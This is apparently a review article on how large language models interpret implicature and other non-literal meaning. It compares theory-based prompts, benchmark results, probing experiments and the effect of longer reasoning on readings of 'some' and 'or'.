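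The Gricean prompt began "Let's think in line with the Gricean theory" and summarised the cooperative principle and the maxims. It then explained that a listener who notices a mismatch between the literal words and a maxim assumes the speaker means something more or different, and uses the context to work out what. The relevance prompt summarised relevance theory in a similar way. Two short prompts named a theory without describing it.

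| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Grice summary | Relevance summary | Grice named | Relevance named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 87.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6% | 69.4% | 77.1% | 77.9% | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| phi-4 | 78.1% | 77.5% | 87.7% | 86.7% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.7% | 69.6% | 79.6% | 75.0% | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 61.2% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 59.2% | 60.4% |
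| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1% | 59.2% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 63.5% | 62.3% |

The Gricean summary beat both baselines in every model. Its lead over the better baseline ranged from 3.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B (3.2 in the paper's text) to 9.6 in phi-4. Sato and colleagues note that with this summary, GPT-4o exceeded the human average and phi-4 matched it. The relevance summary helped every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Plain step-by-step reasoning gave only GPT-4o a real improvement, so writing out reasoning can't explain the effect of the summaries.

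With 520 questions, a score near 65% has a margin of error of about four points, so Llama's gain could be due to chance, but phi-4's almost certainly isn't. The effect of naming a theory is harder to distinguish from chance. Sato and colleagues put it at around 1 to 3 points in larger models. The gains range from 0.4 to 4.2 points for the four models other than Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse than its baselines when the prompt named either theory.

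#### Where the gains came from

The overall scores hide large differences between kinds of question. These are the changes, in points, from the better baseline to the Gricean summary:

| Model | Irony | Broken maxims | Metaphor | Indirect requests | Polite deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +6 | +11 | +6 | +2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | +7 | +12 | +2 | +5 | −2 |
| phi-4 | +16 | +8 | +1 | +8 | +5 |
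| Qwen2.5-14B | +8 | +2 | +8 | +12 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11 | −3 | −2 | +10 | −10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +19 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −11 |

Irony is the only category in which every model gained at least six points, and it accounts for all of Llama-3.1-8B's improvement. GPT-4o's gain on irony depends heavily on the baseline. Its score was 69% with the answer-only prompt, 86% with plain step-by-step reasoning, and 92% with the Gricean summary, a gain of 23 points over the first prompt but only six over the second.

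As one might expect, a summary of the maxims helped the two GPT models most with questions about broken maxims. In one question of the kind that the theory prompts helped GPT-4o answer, Samantha calls her fiancé an innocent person and her father replies, "Undoubtedly, as innocent as a saint." The right answer is that her father thinks she is wrong about her fiancé. The summary did not help Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in this way, perhaps because a model must already be fairly capable to apply an abstract description of a maxim to a story.

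These two models also lost 10 and 11 points on polite deceptions. In a typical item, Henry has been watching television, but he picks up a textbook as his mother comes in and tells her he has been reading, to avoid trouble. The Gricean prompt describes a listener who assumes the speaker is cooperating and looks for an implied message, but Henry is hiding something rather than hinting at it. This mismatch may explain the losses, although the larger models handled the same prompt.

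#### Would any theory have done?

After reviewers asked whether any impressive-sounding theory might work as well, Sato and colleagues tried naming three real theories unrelated to the task: graph theory, computational complexity theory, and X-bar theory, which concerns the structure of phrases. All six models scored below their better baseline with each name.

They also made up two theories of pragmatics. "Majoritarian Consensus Pragmatics" holds that an expression means whatever most people take it to mean. "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory" holds that interpretation depends mainly on how far apart the speakers stand, so that anything said within 50 centimetres is a command. GPT-4o scored 90.0% when the prompt named the second theory without describing it, and 90.2% when it named Grice's. Phi-4 and GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher with the invented name than with Grice's. The gain from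 naming Grice's theory is therefore poor evidence that a model recalls and applies it, since a hint that the question concerns pragmatics may be enough to raise the score.

The evidence is stronger for the full summary, which beat a similarly long description of the majoritarian theory by between 4 and 8 points in every model. The description of the distance theory lowered phi-4's score to 67.8%, ten points below its answer-only score, so the content of a description clearly affects the answers. Sato and colleagues also found little correlation between accuracy and the length of the prompt or output.

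Still, the controls only named graph theory and the other two, so none described an unrelated theory at length. A more useful control would have been one plain sentence telling the model that the speaker may mean something other than the literal words. The Gricean summary contains that advice, and Sato and colleagues chose the five kinds of question because they all depend on non-literal meaning. A prompt that pushed a model away from literal answers would therefore have raised its score, with or without the maxims.

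### Telling the model what kind of hint it has received

Chatbot users want a fitting reply to a hint and don't care whether the model can classify it. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) therefore asked people to judge the replies, using 30 messages they wrote themselves. Some messages imply that the user wants information. Others, such as "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing", imply that the user wants guidance. The rest, such as "I feel so relieved today", express a feeling and call for acknowledgement first.

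In the first experiment, 51 people and five models sorted the messages into these classes. People agreed only moderately. On the median message, 72% chose the most popular class. GPT-4o matched people's most popular class on 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16 and Llama 2 7B on 15. GPT-3.5 matched it on 10, the number expected from guessing among three classes.

In the second experiment, five models answered each message twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that also included a short definition of the message's class and of what such a user wants. 84 people rated samples of the replies from 1 to 5, without seeing the two versions side by side. Averaged over the three classes, the definition raised both perceived relevance and perceived quality by about 0.27 points. Both effects were statistically clear (*p* < 0.001), though ratings differed much more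 between models than between prompts. The improvement was clearest for messages that sought guidance or expressed a feeling. Quality barely changed (0.07 points) for messages that sought information, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the benefit differed between classes.

In the third experiment, 29 other people saw ten pairs of replies side by side and chose the reply from the class-aware prompt 67.6% of the time. Hota and Jokinen drew those pairs from cases where ratings in the second experiment had differed by more than two points, and they note that the figure describes only the selected pairs. A random sample of pairs would probably have given a lower figure.

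The models in the last two experiments did not have to infer what the user wanted, because the prompt stated it. GPT-3.5 could not sort the messages better than chance, so the definition probably gave it information it would have lacked. In real use, an assistant would have to identify the class itself to benefit, and a wrong guess might make the reply worse. The experiments show that people notice and value a reply that fits the hint, which multiple-choice accuracy cannot show.

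### Finding the broken maxim first

A more elaborate approach splits interpretation across several prompts. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, turned Grice's account into a procedure that a language model carries out in stages. They wanted to model how people interpret remarks, so they also checked whether the procedure's errors resembled human ones.

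Suppose that Betsy has been to a talent show and you ask her how your friend Alex performed. She replies, "Alex sang a song." The procedure has four stages:

1. The model checks the reply against a list of Gricean expectations, for example that it gives enough information, and notes every one that the reply seems to violate.
2. A formula picks the most plausible violation.
3. The model receives that violation, without the answer options, and lists four guesses about what Betsy is trying to convey.
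4. The model matches the guesses to the four answer options, and the option with the most matches wins.

Write *u* for the reply and *a* for a sentence describing a violation. The second stage scores each violation by

log [*P*(*a* | *u*) / *P*(*a*)],

which is high when the reply makes the description much more probable than it would otherwise be. Dividing by *P*(*a*) stops the procedure from favouring a description just because its wording is common. For Betsy's reply, the expected violation is that she has said too little, and the right answer is that the performance was dull.

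Tsvilodub and colleagues compared this with a single prompt that showed the four options and asked which one best expressed what the speaker meant. They used 24 new stories, each with five different replies, and the 20 PragMega questions about broken maxims. They report the gains mainly as differences in log-odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A difference of β multiplies the odds by *e*^β.

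With GPT-3.5-turbo the difference was 1.24, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 78%. With Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.28, which would raise 50% to 57%. With GPT-4o it was −0.08, with a margin of error that includes zero. GPT-4o gained on the PragMega questions but not on the larger new set.

The most informative comparisons replace or remove the maxims. In one version, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced the Gricean expectations with irrelevant statements that shared a keyword with them, such as that the answer is "relevant to building a house". In another, they skipped the first two stages and started with the guesses. Averaged over the three models, the full Gricean procedure beat the single prompt by 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the version with irrelevant statements and 0.56 for the version without expectations. Between two thirds and three quarters of the gain therefore remained when the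 model was not asked to look for a broken maxim.

The checking stage itself also worked badly. GPT-3.5-turbo judged that nearly every reply violated almost every maxim, while people reported far fewer violations. For irrelevant or oddly worded replies, the formula often picked a violation other than the one the researchers had built in. The model's guesses were better, and people rated them about as natural as the researchers' own interpretations. Tsvilodub and colleagues cautiously suggest that a good supply of possible interpretations may matter more than working through the maxims. But their procedure also lets the model make four guesses and asks it to reason step by step when matching them to the options, and either advantage over the single prompt could have produced some of the gain.

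### Null results, losses and the sizes compared

Writing out the reasoning can also lower a model's score, as it did for text-davinci-001 in Ruis and colleagues' tests. *Pragmatic Competence Evaluation of Large Language Models for the Korean Language* (2024) reports that solved examples generally helped models in Korean, but that chain-of-thought prompting tended to push them towards literal readings. This fits one of Sato and colleagues' results, in which plain step-by-step reasoning cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on broken maxims from 52% to 40%. Examining a sentence piece by piece may lead a model to the literal meaning, unless the prompt also tells it to look beyond that.

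Changing the language of the prompt had less consistent effects. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a pragmatics test in Slovene, models scored about the same or higher when the instructions and question were in Slovene rather than English, except for the lowest-scoring model, which got 43% with the Slovene prompt and 51% with the English one.

Results can also change with the task. Shulginov, Şimşek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Pragmatic Competence of Large Language Models*, asked models either to detect disagreement in Russian or to name the strategy a speaker used to express it. Large multilingual models did best, especially at simple detection, while the Russian-focused models GigaChat and YaGPT tended to interpret irony and sarcasm more accurately. Sarcasm detection remained well below the human level. These differences are between tasks and models, so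 they do not show that a better-framed prompt would have raised any model's score.

Successful prompts are hard to compare by percentage points gained, because a model that already scores 88% can gain only 12. Comparing them by the share of errors they remove gives a different ranking. In Sato and colleagues' experiment, the Gricean summary removed about half of GPT-4o's errors and 44% of phi-4's, but only 9% of Llama-3.1-8B's. On the items from Ruis and colleagues, Kim and colleagues' worked reasoning removed 55% of the errors that text-davinci-003 made with ordinary solved examples.

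By this measure, stronger models gained more from a description of Grice's theory. But the staged procedure helped GPT-3.5-turbo most and GPT-4o hardly at all, and Arai and Ren's instructions also helped mainly the small models. This may be because a description of the theory is useful only to a model that can apply it, whereas a fixed sequence of steps does some of the organising that a stronger model does unprompted.

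No comparable experiment has tested the theory-based prompts on the newest models. The strongest model tested with them is GPT-4o, released in 2024, and at 94% on PragMega it has little room to improve there. Sato and colleagues suspect that some of the questions it still missed have no definite answer. In one, a teacher says "This one is really sharp" about a new pupil who did poorly in her entrance exam. The answer key labels the remark sarcastic, but a teacher who disagreed with the exam result could say the same thing sincerely.

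## Does a helpful prompt reveal an ability or supply it?

When a new prompt raises a model's score, the model may have had the ability all along and only misunderstood what the testers wanted, or the prompt may have supplied part of the interpretation. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) makes the general point that a successful prompt can show that a model has a capability, but an unsuccessful one does not show that the model lacks it. The first claim needs care in pragmatics, because a prompt can contain the principle the test is supposed to detect.

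### Four things a prompt can add

Some prompts only clarify the form of the answer, as the randomly labelled examples of Ruis and colleagues did. If such a prompt raises a model's score, that is good evidence that the earlier score understated the model's ability, because the prompt gives no information about what speakers mean.

Other prompts specify whether the model should answer based on what the speaker meant or on what strictly follows from the words. When Morosi and colleagues asked whether Paul got €50 for a lawn he had not mowed, GPT-5 mostly kept to strict logic. If it gave the conversational answer when asked what a listener would normally take the speaker, Mary, to mean, that would show that it can draw the inference, but not that it does so without being asked, as people do in ordinary talk.

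A prompt can also state a general rule, such as one of Grice's maxims. A gain then shows that the model can apply the rule to new sentences, but it may have learned the rule from the prompt. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen without showing them any text in those languages. The rules went against the usual patterns of written language. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The models can't have learned these invented languages in training, so Zimmerman and colleagues count the results as evidence that models can work from the meaning of an instruction. This ability is different from already knowing how people imply things.

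Finally, a prompt can include a hint about a particular item, for example that the speaker is being ironic. A gain shows that the model can use the hint. It is little evidence that the model could have worked out the irony itself, and no evidence if the hint gives the answer. Hota and Jokinen, who told models in the prompt what kind of reply a user wanted, warn that such gains "should not be conflated with genuine pragmatic competence".

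Most of the successful prompts combine several of these additions, so the size of a gain doesn't show which one produced it. For example, the summary of Grice's theory that Sato and colleagues used both states a rule and changes the question.

### Melting the butter and causing it to melt

The largest gain from a prompt in this literature is from 0% to 100%. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu, 2026) tested manner implicatures. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he pressed the brake. "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that he did something odder, perhaps throwing an obstacle in its path. The linguist Stephen Levinson called the principle behind this the M-heuristic: "what is said in an abnormal way isn't normal".

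Butnaru and colleagues turned the contrast into a natural language inference task. In this standard format, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. They used 15 verbs in three contexts each, and added eight items based on two of Levinson's examples, for a total of 188. Every item follows the same pattern:

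| Premise | "The chef did this in a normal, direct way." | "The chef did this in an unusual or indirect way." |
|---|---|---|
| The chef melted the butter. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| The chef caused the butter to melt. | Contradiction | Entailment |

They first tried three older models trained specifically for this task. DeBERTa answered "neutral" every time and scored 0%, BART also scored 0%, and RoBERTa got five items right. Then they gave Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model from Google, the same items with three different prompts:

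- The plain prompt asked only whether the premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the hypothesis. Gemini answered "neutral" every time and scored 0%.
- The chain-of-thought prompt asked for reasoning first, and told the model to consider what a speaker would typically imply by choosing that phrasing. Gemini got 41 items right, or 21.8%.
- The metalinguistic prompt stated the M-heuristic, explained the two sentences about Larry, and asked for a judgement "given this principle". Gemini got all 188 right.

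#### Why 0% is not a failure

"Neutral" is a sensible answer to the plain prompt. "The chef caused the butter to melt" is true whether he heated it in a pan or left it in the sun, so the sentence doesn't establish whether the method was normal or unusual. The answer key never counts "neutral" as correct, so a model that relies only on what the words guarantee gets every item wrong. Butnaru and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been doing the semantic task properly. They also acknowledge that they derived the key from theory without asking people to label the items.

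People's use of these sentences is also less clear-cut than the answer key. The study's human baseline comes from experiments Phillip Wolff published in 2003, in which people chose descriptions of events. When one thing acted directly on another, they chose the short form ("stopped the car") about 58% of the time and the long form ("caused the car to stop") about 38%. When something came in between, they chose the long form about 85% of the time and the short form about 5%.

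These figures allow a rough estimate of what a listener should conclude. If direct and indirect events are equally common and speakers choose their words as Wolff's participants did, then

*P*(indirect | long form) = 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.38) ≈ 0.69,

*P*(direct | short form) = 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.05) ≈ 0.92.

The short form is therefore strong evidence of a direct event, but the long form is only moderate evidence of an indirect one. If direct events are four times as common as indirect ones, as they may well be for melting butter, the probability that the long form describes an indirect event falls to about 0.36. People probably use "caused to melt" for direct events less often in ordinary speech than when choosing from a list, which would raise that probability again. Still, none of this justifies calling "in a normal, direct way" a contradiction of "The chef caused the butter to melt".

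#### Why 100% is not proof of prior knowledge

A very short program could also get all 188 items right. It would check whether the premise has the form "caused … to" and whether the hypothesis describes the manner as normal or unusual. It would answer "entailment" if "caused" is paired with "unusual" or the short form with "normal", and "contradiction" otherwise. It would need no information about butter, chefs or why speakers choose their words. The metalinguistic prompt contains all the information needed to write this program. It also directly covers four of the 188 items, which are about Larry and his car.

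Butnaru and colleagues instead think the rise is consistent with pragmatic knowledge that Gemini has but does not use by default. Their main evidence is Gemini's written reasoning under the third prompt, which discussed each verb and object separately instead of repeating a template. They take this as a sign that it was not just memorising labels. But a model that had just encountered the rule would also discuss the verb and object in each item, so the reasoning fits both explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate existing knowledge from adaptation to the prompt.

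The chain-of-thought result is more relevant, because that prompt directed the model to the speaker's choice of words without stating what the choice implies. If Gemini had the knowledge and only needed the right question, its score should have risen a lot. It reached 21.8%, and the correct answers were mostly on items whose correct label is "entailment". Half of those items pair the short form with a normal method, so common sense about how people melt butter is enough to answer them.

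Even so, the low score is weak evidence that the knowledge was missing. A speaker can cancel an implicature, so a model could recognise one and still not label its opposite a contradiction. Such a model could score at most 50% on this test. Gemini's training text may also have included Levinson's principle, perhaps with the same example. But this experiment doesn't distinguish between recalling the principle from a linguistics book and following it in conversation.

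#### A probe that measured grammar

Butnaru and colleagues also looked for unused knowledge inside DeBERTa with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's internal states. The probe distinguished "melted the butter" from "caused the butter to melt" with 100% accuracy at layers 4 through 11 of the model's 24. DeBERTa seemed to represent the contrast but not use it in its answers.

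The researchers then repeated the test with sentences such as "The chef wanted the butter to melt" and "The chef watched the butter melt", which are structured like the long form but do not imply an unusual method. The probe still distinguished them from the short form with 87.5% to 97.5% accuracy. It had mainly been detecting a difference in grammatical complexity, and the researchers withdrew their first interpretation.

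They also compared DeBERTa's representation of each long form with its representations of a direct and an indirect event. "Larry caused the car to stop" was closer to "Larry pressed the brake pedal firmly" than to "Larry threw an obstacle onto the road, forcing the car to halt", and the same held for 29 of 30 such sets. The researchers conclude that the model wrongly groups the long forms with direct events. However, the similarities were all around 0.999 on a scale where 1 means identical, and in the printed example the indirect description is almost twice as long as the other two sentences, so length might explain the pattern. DeBERTa is also a different model from Gemini, so only the three prompts support the claim that Gemini had the knowledge.

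### When the prompt contains the interpretation

An earlier experiment shows the effect of more explicit hints. In *Is the Pope Catholic? Yes, the Pope is Catholic*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) asked models to reply to a remark instead of choosing its meaning from a list. In one story, Annie asks Kelly how many books she plans to read this summer, and Kelly says she has a list of a million books. "That sounds like a great plan" is a fitting reply, while one that takes the million literally is not. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was closer to a reply that fitted the intended meaning or one that fitted the literal meaning, so guessing would score 50%.

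The five models, versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, averaged 50% to 55% on 85 items drawn from PragMega. The researchers then tried seven prompts that either asked for an interpretation before the reply or supplied one. The least helpful had the model write down what the speaker intended. Others asked whether the speaker was being ironic, told the model that the remark was not literal, or named the figure of speech. The last two gave the speaker's true intention, and one of these also named the figure of speech.

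Mistral-Instruct scored about 60% when it worked out the intention itself, and 75% when the prompt gave both the intention and the figure of speech. Naming just the figure of speech helped the models only slightly, so most of the gain came from the intention the researchers supplied. With 85 items, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the rise to 60% is hard to distinguish from random variation, but the rise to 75% is larger.

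A model that already has the right interpretation should not fail a quarter of a test of interpretation, so some of the failures behind the 75% score must come from writing the reply or from scoring it. GPT-4 agreed with individual human judges only 77% of the time, so scoring errors could be common. All five models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### Constraints that models know but do not use

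When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models have recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The models surely know that a car wash washes cars, so this is a more promising case of unused knowledge than the M-heuristic. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 14 models on 100 such scenarios in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. The task concerns practical reasoning more than what a speaker implies, but the problem is similar because the question omits something important.

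Each scenario has four versions. In the original, the constraint applies but nobody mentions it. A second version removes the constraint, as would happen if the user's errand at the car wash did not involve the car. A third states the constraint in a sentence, and a fourth adds a neutral sentence of similar length. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Constraint stated | Neutral sentence added |
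|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 79.2% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6% | 60.4% | 92.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 77.9% | 91.0% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2% | 79.2% | 93.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 62.7% |

In the first column, Claude Opus 4.6 scores much higher than GPT-5.4 at noticing the hidden constraint, but the second column shows that it also often gave the constrained answer when there was no constraint. Part of its high score may come from a preference for the cautious option. Seven of the 14 models showed this pattern clearly, and the two GPT-OSS models showed the reverse.

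Stating the constraint raised Llama-4's score by 29 points compared with the neutral sentence, the baseline Li and colleagues use, but by only 13 points compared with the original version. The two gains differ because the neutral sentence lowered every model's score, presumably by distracting the model.

General advice worked much worse than stating the constraint. The researchers told ten models to reason step by step, list the preconditions, break down the goal, or imagine that the obvious resource was missing. On average, these instructions raised accuracy by one to four points where the constraint applied and lowered it by more than 40 points where it did not, as the models had started mentioning the constraint almost everywhere. Testing only the original items would have shown just the small gain. The exact size of the drop is doubtful, because the paper lists an impossible accuracy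 below zero in a related experiment on reasoning length, and the researchers may have miscalculated these scores too.

To show that the models contain knowledge of the constraint, Li and colleagues trained probes on two of them. On scenarios not seen in training, the probes detected whether the constraint applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. The signal they found was only weakly related to how strongly each model preferred the right answer. The researchers conclude that the knowledge is present in the models but does not reach the decision.

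The probe on DeBERTa is a reason for caution. Removing a constraint also changes the wording of a scenario, and the probes may have detected some regular difference in wording. That would also explain why the signal was so weakly related to the answers. A control like the one with "wanted" and "watched" would help settle this, as would asking each model whether a car must be present at a car wash.

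The researchers also tried activation patching, which means copying part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They copied the state at the end of the prompt that stated the constraint into a run on the original prompt. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the typical odds of the right answer over the tempting one from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. The odds changed much less where there was no constraint. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching had almost no effect.

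The Qwen result shows that the model can act on the constraint once the information is in the right place. But the inserted state comes from a prompt that stated the constraint, so inserting it is like giving the model a hint internally. The result does not show that the model had worked out the constraint from the original question.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The metalinguistic prompt in the butter experiment may have helped partly by steering Gemini away from "neutral". An equally long passage about an irrelevant theory would test this, as would removing "neutral" from the options. A model that picked at random between the two remaining labels would score about 50%, so 50% is a fairer baseline than 0% for judging what the rule contributed. Sato and colleagues came closest to the irrelevant-theory control when they named unrelated theories and described invented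 ones. They also tried a general instruction to plan before solving the problem. GPT-4o scored 86.9% with this instruction, about the same as with plain step-by-step reasoning and well below its score with the summary of Grice's theory.

Reversing the rule in the prompt would test whether a model brings any knowledge of its own. The prompt could claim that long-winded wording signals a normal event. If Gemini then gave the reversed answers on all 188 items, its original 100% would show only that it follows instructions. If it made more mistakes with the false rule than with the true one, its existing knowledge was probably interfering. This control works only for models that can follow a reversed rule. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models, given examples that labelled positive film reviews as negative and negative ones as positive, gave the reversed label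 only 51.6% and 52.6% of the time on two sets of reviews. Guessing would produce about the same result, so it isn't clear what these models had learned from the examples.

Cancelled implicatures would expose a model that applies a true rule mechanically. In "The chef caused the butter to melt by heating it in a pan, as he always does", the long form no longer suggests anything unusual, but the short program would still output that interpretation. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues provide cancelled items that serve this purpose for other implicatures, but they did not combine them with a prompt that states a theory. They consider success on their test necessary but not sufficient for understanding implicatures. The scenarios without a constraint in the car-wash study serve a similar purpose, and they revealed a drawback that the original items had hidden.

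The remaining control is to test phenomena that the prompt does not mention, which Butnaru and colleagues say their own experiment lacks. A prompt could explain only what "caused to" suggests, and the test could include Grice's singer who "produced a series of sounds". The prompt would have to omit the general principle, because the model could otherwise apply it to the singer as it did to the butter. The experiment would also need a comparison prompt that only asks what the speaker probably meant. If both prompts helped equally with the singer, explaining "caused to" would have added nothing beyond changing the question. If the comparison prompt by itself produced high scores on both ordinary and cancelled items, that would be strong evidence that the model had the ability before anyone stated a rule.

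## Does longer reasoning make a model more pragmatic?

Besides changing the prompt, users of many reasoning models can switch reasoning on or off or choose a level of effort. In most models that researchers have compared across these settings, more reasoning led to more literal readings of "some" and "or". It also improved many inferences that depend on a particular context.

### Two predictions from experiments on people

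*Some utterances are underinformative* (Bott and Noveck, 2004) tested two accounts of how people get from "some" to "not all". According to relevance theory, listeners make the inference when the extra work seems worthwhile. According to the default account, which Levinson defended, listeners make the inference automatically, and cancelling it takes work.

The two accounts make opposite predictions about sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals". It is logically true, but a person who takes it to mean that not all elephants are mammals will call it false. If the inference takes effort, "false" should be the slower answer, but if it is automatic, "true" should be slower because the person first has to undo the inference. *Some inferences still take time* (Huang and Snedeker, 2018) summarises the result by saying that people who answered "false" took longer. People also reject such sentences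 less often when they have to answer quickly or hold something else in memory.

Psychologists still dispute what this means. Some experiments found that people draw the inference immediately when the context makes the stronger word "all" salient, while others found a delay. Children accept such sentences far more often than adults do, but they choose the middle score when given a three-point scale, so they apparently notice that something is wrong and tolerate it.

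Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, applied the two accounts to reasoning models. More thinking should produce more "not all" readings if the model needs it to derive the implicature, but fewer if the model starts with the implicature and uses the thinking to check what the words strictly entail.

### The same model with more and less thinking

Kou and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed and changed only the amount of reasoning. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one cannot isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the two also differ in training. In a typical item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model must answer whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". "Yes" is the pragmatic reading and "no" is the literal one.

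Write *R* for the share of a model's answers that take the pragmatic reading. The effect of thinking is then

Δ*R* = *R*(with thinking) − *R*(without thinking).

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a switch for turning thinking off. In open models without a switch, the researchers inserted an empty block where the reasoning would go, and for GPT-5 and gpt-oss they compared the lowest effort setting with the highest. These are some of the changes, in percentage points. The last column gives the change in accuracy on yes-or-no exchanges from the collection of Ruis and colleagues:

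| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | +3.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | +26.0 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +2.5 |

In 30 of 40 open models, thinking caused a clear drop in pragmatic readings of at least one of the two words. Four models became more pragmatic, five showed no clear change, and one became more literal only in the yes-or-no format. The main test had only about 30 items per word, so the researchers repeated it with 300 for many of the models. In this larger test, thinking reduced Qwen3-8B's pragmatic readings by 37.7 percentage points for both words, from 38.8% to 1.1% in the case of "some".

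Thinking mostly improved inferences that depend on context. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 10.7 points on figurative language, 17.5 points on another set of indirect answers, and 22.2 points on presuppositions. Several of the gains on indirect answers in the table, including Qwen3-8B's, could be due to chance. Thinking also changed how models interpreted words such as "good", which suggests "not excellent", but the pattern differed from that for "some". Qwen3 models with at least eight billion parameters interpreted these words slightly more pragmatically when thinking, while the four-billion-parameter model interpreted them less pragmatically.

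Kou and colleagues conclude that the default account fits these results better than the effort account, which predicts a rise everywhere. The fit is loose, however. Even without thinking, Qwen3-8B gave the "not all" reading to fewer than half of the items, so that reading was hardly its default in the ordinary sense. The researchers use "default" only for whatever a model answers without thinking. They also predicted that pragmatic readings would fall in total across all their items of this kind, including those with modal verbs. In Qwen3-14B the total did not fall, because modals did not follow the same pattern as "some" and "or".

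In the human experiments that Kou and colleagues cite, most adults rejected sentences of the kind Bott and Noveck used. The models behaved differently. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B gave the literal answer to 96.7% of these sentences, so thinking had little room to make it more literal.

### Literal readings and a preference for "no"

A model that says "no" more often after reasoning would also look more literal on this test. Kou and colleagues therefore reworded the question so that "no" became the pragmatic answer, asking whether the speaker had left it open that not all teenagers criticize Guy. Gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B still became more literal about "some", by 11.7 and 31.7 points, but Qwen3-8B became 22.7 points more pragmatic. Qwen3-8B answered "no" more often under both wordings, so part of its large drop in the main test may reflect a general tendency to answer "no".

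This explanation is unlikely for GPT-5. When the researchers removed the speaker's sentence from the question, GPT-5 said "yes" more often at high effort than at low effort. That tendency would have raised its pragmatic score in the main test, but the score fell.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the opposite problem, because most of its apparent gain from thinking was probably a preference for "yes". With thinking on, it looked much more pragmatic in the yes-or-no format, but it also answered "yes" more often when there was no speaker's sentence to interpret, and it became more literal when the researchers reversed the question. In a third format, where the model chose whether the second statement must be true, may be true or false, or must be false, thinking lowered Sonnet's pragmatic readings by 5.1 points for "some" and 15.6 for "or". Claude Opus 4.8 moved slightly towards the pragmatic reading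 under both wordings of the yes-or-no question, so its smaller gain may be real. The DeepSeek-V4 models also became more pragmatic about "some", but the researchers tested them only in the yes-or-no format.

Of the 24 models that took the three-way test on the larger set, 21 became more literal on at least one of the two words. This format removes the words "yes" and "no" as a source of bias, but it also changes the question to whether the second sentence "must be true" if the first is true. "Not all teenagers criticize Guy" does not have to be true just because some of them do, so the literal answer is correct here. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that this version is about inference rather than the speaker's beliefs, and they use it only to check for bias.

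Some items in the main test are also questionable. In one example from the paper, the speaker says "All teenagers criticize Guy", and the model has to say whether the speaker believes that "Some teenagers criticize Guy" is false. The test counts "yes" as the pragmatic answer, on the grounds that "some" conveys "not all". But most people would surely say that a speaker who thinks all teenagers criticize Guy also thinks that some do. The mixture of items can also matter a lot. Thinking lowered Qwen3.8-27B's pragmatic readings by 59.7 points when both sentences contained a negation, and raised them by 56.2 points when only the first did. No people answered the same questions, so we can't use human scores to judge which items are reasonable.

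### Cutting the reasoning short

To find out when the reading changes, Kou and colleagues let a model finish its reasoning, then cut the trace short and made the model answer from what remained. They did this at several points, such as after the first 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), up to 2,048 tokens. The answer at each point shows what the reasoning supports so far.

With an empty reasoning trace, Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic reading of "some", the one most people would choose, 35.8% of the time, close to its score with thinking switched off. The figure rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens of thinking, then fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. The effort account would predict the rise, and the default account the fall.

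In 67.4% of the individual traces, the model gave a pragmatic answer at some earlier point and a literal one at the end, a pattern the researchers call "entertain, then cancel". The figure is probably a little too high, because one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight points was enough, and an undecided model has several chances to give one. In another 31.4%, the answer was literal at every point.

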